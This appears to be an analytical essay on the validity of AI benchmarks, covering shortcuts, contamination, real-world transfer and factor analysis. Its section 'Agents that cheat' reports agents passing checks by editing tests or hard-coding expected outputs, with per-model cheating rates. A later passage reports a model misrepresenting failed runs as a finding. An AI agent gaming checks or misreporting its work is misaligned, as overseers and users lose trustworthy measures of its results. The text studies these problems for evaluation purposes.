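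Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It should usually be impossible to know the answer without the first sentence. But on SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs, the classifier was right 69.0% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 34.3%, and the best system given both sentences scored 89.3%.

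How SNLI was built helps explain this. Online workers saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence that had to be true, one that had to be false and one that could be either. They often wrote the false sentence by adding a "not", so certain words became associated with certain answers. A classifier can learn those associations from hundreds of thousands of examples.

Poliak and colleagues ran the same check on ten collections. The classifier did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of them, but not on the other four. On one of the six, it also beat the best published result for systems that saw the full input. The shortcut therefore came from how people made particular tests, and did not affect every test of this kind.

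The best system's score of 89.3% is 55 points above the 34.3% baseline, but a system could make more than half of that gain without seeing the first sentence of each pair. The score is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning about pairs of sentences than it seems. This doesn't prove that the best system relied on the shortcut, only that it could have. To find out what a system relies on, researchers need items on which the shortcut and the real ability give different answers.

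### The word-overlap shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test of that kind, called HANS. They suspected that systems assumed the second sentence must be true if all its words appear in the first. This works for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge". It fails if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words in a different order.

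They tested three versions of the shortcut:

- **Lexical overlap:** the second sentence uses only words from the first, in any order.
- **Subsequence:** the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced", but it was the doctor who danced.
- **Constituent:** the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains "the artist slept", but doesn't tell us whether the artist slept.

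HANS has 10,000 pairs for each version of the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues generated them from templates so that the shortcut gives the right answer on only half of them. They then tested four systems that had scored high on MNLI, a more varied successor to SNLI. All four were nearly always right where the shortcut worked. Where it failed, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, while guessing would have scored 50%.

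Scores far below chance are more informative than scores near chance. A system that guessed would get about half of these items right, so one that gets nearly all of them wrong must be following a rule that gives wrong answers on them. Overall accuracy would have hidden this. When half the pairs are matches, a system that calls every pair a match scores 50%, the same as a guesser, and its F1 of 0.67 looks even better.

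The training data favored the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in MNLI where lexical overlap gave the right answer and only 261 where it didn't. In about half of the 261, only the first sentence contained "not" or a similar word, so a system could get those right by adding a shortcut about negation while keeping the one about overlap.

Later results on HANS are uneven. Systems of the older type, with ordinary training, have not improved. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT still correctly answers only 1% to 10% of the items where the shortcut fails, depending on the version, and that the best of several corrective training methods raises this to between 19% and 55%. Gupta and colleagues' best results were 98.9% on lexical overlap items but only 70.3% on subsequence items and 71.2% on constituent items.

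GPT-4 showed a similar pattern. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) reports that, on HANS items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, GPT-4 got more than 90% of the lexical overlap items right but fewer than half of the subsequence and constituent items. It had largely overcome the original form of the shortcut without any special training for HANS, but not the other two.

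### People fail altered tests too

A natural objection is that failing an altered test doesn't show that an ability is absent. People who can read still misread trick questions and miss the second "the" when a sentence has two in a row. If competent people would also do worse on the altered test, a system's lower score may just mean that the test is harder.

The objection is right about some of the published numbers. When Jia and Liang kept the worst result over several versions of a question, the online workers' F1 fell from 92.6% to 79.5%. Much of that fall comes from keeping the worst result, which would lower any reader's score even without misleading sentences. Someone with a 3% chance of a slip on each attempt has about a 14% chance of at least one slip in five attempts. The figures for a single misleading sentence chosen at random are fairer. On that test, people lost 3.4 points and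 the sixteen systems lost 28.8.

People and systems also made different mistakes. When people switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the misleading sentence only 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the systems. Comparisons like this are the best reply to the objection that the altered items are unfair, but they require researchers to test people on the same items. Without human scores, it is hard to tell how much of a drop in a system's score is due to unfair alterations.

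Some HANS items could reasonably mislead people too. "The judges heard the actors resigned" is awkward, and a hurried reader might well agree that the judges heard the actors. But BERT also got 0% on pairs in ordinary English, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

Still, the objection is right that a system may have an ability and not use it, which limits what these experiments can establish. McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that BERT could distinguish the subject of a sentence from its object in another task, even though it scored 0% on the HANS examples that swapped the two. Adding examples like those in HANS to its training data reduced these errors.

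*The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (Tran, Do and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar hidden ability. Tran and colleagues trained models on the version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions, then added misleading sentences to paragraphs that did contain the answer. One model, RoBERTa, often switched from the right answer to "no answer", and its F1 was 58.0%. When they forced it to give an answer, its F1 rose to 75.1%, compared with 70.5% for the same model trained on the original SQuAD. The training had helped it to recognise the misleading sentences, but the ordinary score did not show this.

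A high score on an altered test can also be misleading. Jia and Liang retrained one system on paragraphs with misleading sentences, and its F1 on the altered test rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they then put the misleading sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and used different fake answers, the score dropped to 39.2%. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to distrust the usual fake answers.

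If a small change to a test hardly affects people but cuts a system's score in half, the original score overstated how reliably the system could do the task. Other experiments are needed to tell whether the system lacks the ability altogether or has it and doesn't use it. A hospital that wants software to read patient notes may not care much about the difference, since either kind of system would give it wrong answers.

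### Contamination

A language model can also score well because its training data contained test items or close copies of them, which is called contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's problems by itself and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It will get that fifth right and 60% of the rest, and so score 68%. A stronger model that can solve 90% and has memorised the same fifth will score 92%. Contamination adds eight points for the weaker model and two for the stronger one, which narrows the gap between them from 30 points to 24. If only the weaker model had memorised the answers, the gap would be 22 points.

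A developer can search its own training text for test items, but outsiders usually can't, because the text is secret. Outsiders can instead write new items of the same kind and compare the scores. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues had people write more than a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems. Models that assigned higher probability to the exact wording of the old problems tended to lose more, which suggests memorisation. The leading models of the time lost little, so memorisation explains little of their high scores on GSM8K.

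New items detect memorisation but can miss shortcuts. If the same kind of worker writes new sentence pairs under the same instructions, the false sentences will probably contain "not" as often as before, and a system that relies on that word will do as well on the new test. Shortcuts probably also explain why SQuAD systems kept their scores on new Wikipedia paragraphs but scored lower on paragraphs with a misleading sentence added. To rule out both problems, a benchmark maker needs new items and altered ones.

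Contamination is still a concern. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, say that researchers have documented it across widely used tests. Their report for RAND, a policy research organisation, recommends tests with new questions every month, tests that a program generates at the moment of use, and secret tests with strict limits on access. But secret tests prevent contamination only if the developers don't have the questions.

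FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems by Epoch AI, shows how difficult it can be to ensure that a model hasn't trained on the test problems. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, recount that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and then advertised its o3 model partly by citing its FrontierMath score. The two organisations did not disclose the arrangement until o3 was announced, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. None of this shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, but anyone reading the score had to trust the company that benefited from it.

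A developer can also raise a model's score by training it on examples that closely resemble the test items, without using the items themselves. Branford and Kraft say that people suspect developers of doing this to get high scores on SWE-bench, the test of fixing real software bugs. This is harder to detect than copying, and harder to condemn, since people also learn by practising on similar problems. The score still measures skill at fixing that kind of bug, but it becomes a poorer guide to how the model would handle other programming work.

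Developers can also raise their scores by entering different models in different tests. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the company did this with its Llama 4 models in 2025 and that the results were "fudged a little bit". Suppose one version scores 80% on coding and 60% on mathematics, while another scores 60% and 80%. Reporting the better score for each test would suggest that a single model scored 80% on both, when neither did. This is especially misleading when readers take high scores on several tests as a sign of general capability.

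### Agents that cheat

Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands and editing files. An automatic check usually decides whether the agent succeeded. For a software bug, the check might be a set of tests that the repaired program has to pass. An agent can pass by fixing the bug, but it may also be able to pass by editing the tests, or by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. If nobody looks at what the agent did, all three count as success.

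Suppose one agent can honestly complete 50% of a benchmark's tasks and cheats successfully on 40% of the rest. It will score 70% and rank above an agent that can complete 60% and never cheats. The first agent has an ability that the second hasn't shown, since finding a loophole can take skill, but it isn't the ability the benchmark is named for.

Gray Swan (December 2026), a security startup, reports large differences between models in "Frontier Hazard Tracker", a public record of its own safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, it found these rates of cheating:

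| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

We can't use these rates to work out how many points to subtract from a model's score on another benchmark. That benchmark may have no loophole, or its makers may check for cheating, and an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. The rates also come from only 25 scenarios, and a different set could have given quite different results. But a spread from under 1% to over 60% is large enough to matter when comparing agents. Benchmark makers can limit the effect of cheating on scores by reading samples of what agents did, keeping the final checks where agents can't reach them, and counting runs with cheating as failures.

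### How often benchmark makers check

Benchmark makers could check for many of these problems before publishing, but they often give no evidence that they did. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so for most benchmarks a reader can't tell from the published results whether a small lead is more than luck. Branford and Kraft, summarising the same review, add that more than half of the benchmarks had either a contested definition of what they were measuring or no definition.

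A benchmark can be informative even if its makers never checked what it measures. SQuAD had serious shortcuts, yet systems that scored higher on it also did better on product reviews and on paragraphs with misleading sentences. Branford and Kraft therefore go too far when they conclude that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks largely useless and misleading. But without a check on what a benchmark measures, readers can't tell a test like SQuAD from a worse one.

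Some of the checks are easy to run. A benchmark maker can repeat what Poliak and colleagues did by hiding part of each item, running a system on what is left, and publishing that score next to the ordinary one. Testing people on altered items takes more work, but Jia and Liang did it in 2017 with three online workers per question.

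## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

Even a benchmark with no shortcuts or contamination only measures how a system performs on test items. The system's users want outcomes such as a timely evacuation or a program that works. How much a higher score helps them depends on what else has to happen to produce those outcomes.

### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecast scores closely match what emergency managers need to know, which is where the storm will go and how strong its winds will be. Forecasters score a track forecast by the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions, and an intensity forecast by the error in wind speed. A model also can't have memorised the answers, because the storm hasn't happened yet.

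Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Nature* that its weather model's three-day cyclone forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Progress of that size used to take about a decade. In WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports that, through September 6, 2026, the model's track forecasts were better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by as much as 30% at five days.

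The first Atlantic hurricane of the year, Isaias, did not form until October, so every hurricane in Lowry's comparison was in the Pacific. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. One storm proves little, but the model had also been among the best in the 2025 Atlantic season.

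A model that forecasts a storm's track well may not forecast its intensity well. DeepMind's model was only about as good as the official forecasts on intensity. In 2025, an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts showed great promise on track, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple forecast based on historical averages.

The average error also doesn't measure how steady the forecasts are. Suppose a model's successive forecasts put landfall 50 miles west of the true spot, then 50 miles east, 40 west and 40 east, while the official forecasts put it 60, 55, 50 and 45 miles west. The model's average error is smaller, 45 miles against 52.5, but officials who followed it would have changed their minds three times about which towns to evacuate.

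DeepMind's model had the smallest track error for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September 2026, but its early forecasts shifted from one run to the next. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. The center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady.

According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the center began using AI models in its operations in June 2025 and added DeepMind's to some of its blended forecasts in 2026. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, said that the human specialist "becomes more important than ever". His claim is hard to defend on track error alone, since in hindsight the specialists would have done better by copying the model. His better argument is that specialists use live aircraft and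 satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, and can tell when to doubt a sudden shift in a model's forecast.

### Legal research

Vendors of legal research software sold AI tools that look up documents before answering. Based on how they had built the tools, they advertised them as free of hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) recounts that Magesh and colleagues (2025) then tested such tools and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Magesh and colleagues had preregistered the study, committing to a method before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose the analysis that made the tools look worst.

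The study measured the tools' answers, but the harm from wrong answers depends on whether lawyers catch them. If 17% of answers contain a hallucination and the errors are independent, a lawyer who asks ten questions has an 84% chance of getting at least one. If lawyers catch nine out of ten hallucinations, the chance of missing at least one falls to 16%. A firm can't work out how many its lawyers will catch from the tool's design or error rate. It would have to test that on its own cases, and Reynolds points out that such a study might replace the benchmark instead of building on it.

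### Would anyone accept the patch?

In SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs, a bug counts as fixed if the repaired program passes a set of automatic tests. In a real project, maintainers also read each proposed change, or patch, and decide whether to accept it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches by five models. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

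They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, compared with 35 points without it.

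Some rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't fix the bug. The second group is much worse for a user, because the software didn't work even though it had passed the tests.

The benchmark was also a poor guide to which upgrades mattered. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60 out of 95, but maintainers accepted hardly any more. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the number rose only to 63, and most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't score.

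METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally revises a patch after hearing the maintainer's objections. The study also includes no models newer than 2025. METR found some sign that acceptance was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR analyzed only models that had been the best of their time.

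The benchmark's tests also reject some working fixes because, as OpenAI points out, developers write tests to check one particular change. METR found only one such case among the 27 bugs it checked. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. Flawed tasks matter more as models improve. If 25 of the 500 tasks are impossible to pass, they make up an eighth of the failures of a model that fails 200 tasks, but half the failures of a model that fails 50.

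### Do developers work faster?

An acceptable patch saves no time if the developer spends longer instructing the model and checking its work than writing the patch would have taken. In early 2025, METR tested whether AI saved time for experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). At the time, the best models could fix 40% to 52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified by themselves.

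METR began a second trial in August 2025. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, suggest that AI had started to help:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later figures probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

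Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take five hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on six of them and by 80% on the other four, for a total saving of 38%. If the developer leaves those four out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

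METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published in November, avoids most of these problems by giving everyone the same task and access to AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that the newer model was more useful for that task. However, the study can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI, and most research is harder to score than a script's running time.

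### More code than finished software

When a whole company adopts AI, the results depend even more on things other than the model. "AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review" (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise.

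AI evidently didn't stop the firm from meeting its target, but the order itself may have contributed to the increase. Developers under pressure might work longer hours or split the same work into smaller pull requests. The steady rate of reversals is somewhat reassuring about quality, but it doesn't capture faults that nobody has noticed or that developers fixed with a later change.

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match.

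A gap of this size could arise even if the extra code was useful, because writing code is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose it takes 36% of the time, and planning, reviewing and testing take the rest. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the whole job takes 77% as long, so the same team can release 30% more. A model that wrote code instantly would raise releases by only 56%. But the gap could also arise because much of the new code adds little that users want.

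*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) gives more direct evidence of a bottleneck. It uses records from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times, and compares changes at firms that had adopted it with changes at firms that hadn't yet. Coding productivity rose, but the gains didn't fully carry through to software output. With AI agents, code reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for changes.

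Review time depends partly on how much correction the model's code needs and partly on how many reviewers a firm has. A firm could get more out of the same model by hiring reviewers, or benefit from a better model without changing anything else. Slow growth in releases is therefore weak evidence that coding benchmarks overstate what models can do. Fast growth in pull requests is also weak evidence that a model is good.

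### From test problems to research mathematics

In mathematics, test scores rose first and research results followed. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), Benjamin Todd looks back at his forecast that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, but models reached 94% by September. OpenAI says on its launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level, and has already helped solve long-open problems.

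OpenAI's models have proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures of analysis. The models found the proof on October 18, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day (OpenAI, "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding", October 2026).

The proof shows that the FrontierMath scores reflected real ability and not just skill at exam questions, although the 94% may still be somewhat inflated. Outsiders had to trust OpenAI not to have trained on FrontierMath's problems, but no model could have memorised this proof, because nobody had found it before.

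Gains in mathematics probably carried over so well because the test resembles the work. A FrontierMath problem has a definite answer that a program can check, and a program can also check a proof. To be valid, a proof does not have to suit a client's taste or fit a release schedule. Mathematics is therefore a poor guide to work where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

A few famous proofs also don't give a success rate. If models solve five open problems, it matters whether they tried ten or ten thousand. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses the organization's benchmark of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Because the list of problems is fixed, failures count too, and any success is new mathematics.

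### Benchmarks built from paid work

For most jobs, no program can check whether the work is good, so some benchmark makers start from things people are paid to do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare three of these benchmarks:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 480, in banking, consulting and law | 240 freelance projects, mostly multimedia |
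| Source | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them | Freelancers had done them for clients |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files too | Only what the task needs |
| Grading | Experts compare AI and human work | An AI model checks a list of facts | Experts compare AI and human work |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

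To build GDPval, OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a customer's price quote from a spreadsheet. Other experts then compare the model's file with one by a professional and say which they prefer, or call it a tie. The top score of 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties.

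A 74% score doesn't mean AI could do 74% of these people's jobs. The model gets complete instructions and hands in one finished file, while a real account manager might first have to find out what the customer wants and then revise the quote twice. A preference also doesn't show how bad the losing file was, and one wrong price could cost more than several well-formatted quotes are worth. About 5% of the tasks have become easier with time, such as a request to forecast an energy market for a period that has now passed.

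Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that a benchmark of frontier models shouldn't choose fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their rival benchmark leaves out government and real estate, and includes chip design and cybersecurity. This choice makes sense for comparing the most expensive models, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how much of the economy's office work AI can do.

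The Remote Labor Index is closer to a real market, because its tasks are projects that clients actually bought. When the index was released, the best agent completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. According to Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, that agent would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 that freelancers had earned. Its share of the pay, 1.2%, was lower than its completion rate because the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

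The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a later top score of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. Some of the rise came from a better setup. In the first evaluations, agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. Later they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise their drafts. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3% with a similar setup, so much of Fable 5's lead probably came from the model itself, though Fable 5 also had a larger budget.

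The center also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent, which put GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human judges. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but badly overstated how often their work was acceptable. For example, when asked for a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a bathroom, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't based on that model. A judge who doesn't open the 3D file won't notice this.

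### Trying to automate an office

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that staff graded the results against the standards they would apply to a colleague. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

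OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. When the model ran a small experiment on other models, however, it limited their output so severely that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who had seen only the ARC-AGI-3 score would probably not have expected this mistake. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues more generally that scores on abstract puzzles don't predict practical performance, but its evidence is a few charts of older models.

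The result was the same for the next generation of models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November, and none met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of Epoch's index of general capabilities, which combines many benchmarks.

A draft that meets 65% of the criteria can be useful if fixing it is quicker than starting from scratch. A sudden change could still come later, because work that has to meet every criterion behaves like an exact-match score, which gives no partial credit. Hong and colleagues expect the economic effects to grow as models reach the full standard on more tasks.

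Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch partly automated that work and removed the task from its evaluation. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score could stay at 65% for years while AI takes over more of the office's work.

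## Do scores on many benchmarks reveal one general ability?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Charles Spearman found the same pattern in human test scores in 1904 and explained it by a single general factor that influences scores on all the tests. Researchers now often use factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of his work, to estimate how many abilities a collection of AI benchmarks measures.

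### Factor analysis with three tests

Suppose five language models take three tests:

| | Coding | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30 | 20 | 75 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Model 3 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Model 4 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Model 5 | 70 | 50 | 85 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, regardless of their averages and ranges. Coding scores have a correlation of 0.8 with both maths and reading scores, while maths and reading scores have a correlation of 0.7 with each other.

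A factor is an unobserved quantity that would account for these correlations. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If a single factor explains everything the tests have in common, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings, so we can calculate the loadings from the three correlations. The square of coding's loading is 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.7, or 0.91, so its loading is 0.96. Maths and reading each have a loading of 0.84.

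Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance, or spread in scores, that the factor accounts for. This share is 91% for coding and 70% for each of the other two tests, an average of 77%. The rest of each test's variance is specific to that test and includes luck.

Researchers also report two other percentages that sound similar. One comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, including variance specific to each test. In this example, that sum, called the first component, captures 84%. The other is the first factor's share of common variance, which excludes the test-specific part and is 100% here because there is only one factor. A "72%" in one paper and a "50%" in another may therefore measure different things.

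Three tests can't show whether there is a second factor, because three loadings are enough to reproduce three correlations exactly. Twelve tests have 66 correlations, which twelve loadings may fail to reproduce. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers usually look at eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each component captures, in units of one test's variance. The first eigenvalue in the example is 2.53 out of 3. The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis, which is usually stricter, generates random scores for the same number of models and tests and keeps only components with larger eigenvalues than chance would normally produce.

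### A fact about a group of models

The factor comes from differences between models, so it depends on which models are in the table. If we drop Models 1 and 2, the correlation between maths and reading goes from 0.7 to −0.5, and the evidence for a general factor disappears even though the three remaining models haven't changed.

Correlations can also come from something outside the abilities. Schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to know more words, because older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Factor analysis of shoe sizes and vocabulary scores would find a strong common factor, but it would reflect differences in age rather than a single trait that produces both.

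AI models' scores on different benchmarks could also rise together without a single general ability behind them. Suppose that training on code improves only coding and training on maths improves only maths, but every developer buys more of both each year. Newer models would be better at both, so the two scores would be highly correlated even though neither skill helped the other. A general factor is therefore compatible with a single mechanism inside each model, but isn't evidence of one by itself.

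### How many factors have researchers found?

Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared 591 language models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, as Zhu (2026) recounts in *One Capability or Many*. The general factor correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size, so size would account for a little over a third of the variation in the factor.

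Other studies found more factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three across 29 models and 27 tasks, and Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The number depends partly on the rule used to decide how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues combined a threshold for total variance with the Kaiser rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1. In a dataset of that size, even random scores would give more than eight such eigenvalues. A stricter rule might therefore have kept fewer factors, though this doesn't mean the eight are noise.

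Kearns (2026) examined how much of the pattern comes from model size. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, a single factor explained 72% of common variance and tracked the number of parameters. Kearns then subtracted from each score the part predicted by the model's scale. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. If scale were all the tests had in common, it should have fallen to about zero. However, models of the same size can differ in the quality of their training data, which could raise or lower all their scores together.

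### One factor for prediction, or several?

Developers of leading models mostly don't publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release dates instead. The scores came from a July 6, 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Artificial Analysis runs every test itself under the same conditions. Zhu's dataset covers twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, counting one model at three levels of reasoning effort as three configurations. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

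Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the parallel analysis threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so both parallel analysis and the Kaiser rule indicated one factor.

To calculate the first factor's share of common variance, Zhu had to extract more factors than the rule allowed, since a single factor's share is always 100%. With three factors, the first accounted for 74.5%. This figure isn't very stable. It rose to 90.2% when Zhu counted each base model only once, and to 94.5% when Zhu used ranks instead of scores.

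Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. After Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that fall runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so release date could explain much of the factor's dominance or almost none of it. The adjustment also removes real progress, since later models are better partly because of better training.

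Zhu mainly wanted to know whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure something different from academic ones. Four of the twelve benchmarks were economic, including GDPval, the test of office tasks. Parallel analysis did not find a separate factor for them. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four loaded mainly on the same one. But a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers had a loading of 0.69 on that factor, higher than the loadings of two economic benchmarks, so these tests may have something other than paid work in common.

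Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, checking the predictions on models left out of the fitting. The plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero. (The first of the three factors, used alone, explained only 11%. Zhu notes that its direction is only weakly determined by these data, so the plain average is the better single number.)

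Several factors can help with prediction even though parallel analysis keeps only one. Parallel analysis tests whether a second factor is larger than chance would normally produce with 96 models. A smaller factor can still improve predictions if it recurs in new models. For example, if some models are slightly better at multi-step work than their average scores suggest, that difference helps to predict their GDPval scores.

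Using three factors improved the predictions for the other eight benchmarks by at least as much, so the gain doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special. When predicting one economic benchmark, Zhu could also draw on the other three. Hiding all four at once would have been a better test. The advantage also reversed with two methods based on decision trees, though these made worse predictions overall. The 77% result is probably more useful for someone choosing a model, because it means that a model's average on eleven benchmarks gives a good estimate of its score on the twelfth.

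### Tests with different names

If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test. Desai and colleagues checked this using 53 models and 56 benchmarks (17 on capabilities and 39 on safety), grouped by the concept each was supposed to measure. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, leaving 48.

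Rankings on tests named for different abilities often correlated as strongly as rankings on tests named for the same ability, except in the case of summarisation.

Desai and colleagues also tried to predict which individual questions each model would answer correctly. For each pair of benchmarks, they first described each model with one ability covering both, then with a separate ability for each. They measured how much using separate abilities improved the area under the ROC curve. The average improvement was 0.011 when they paired a reasoning test with a knowledge test, and 0.016 when they paired two reasoning tests. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating one reasoning test from another.

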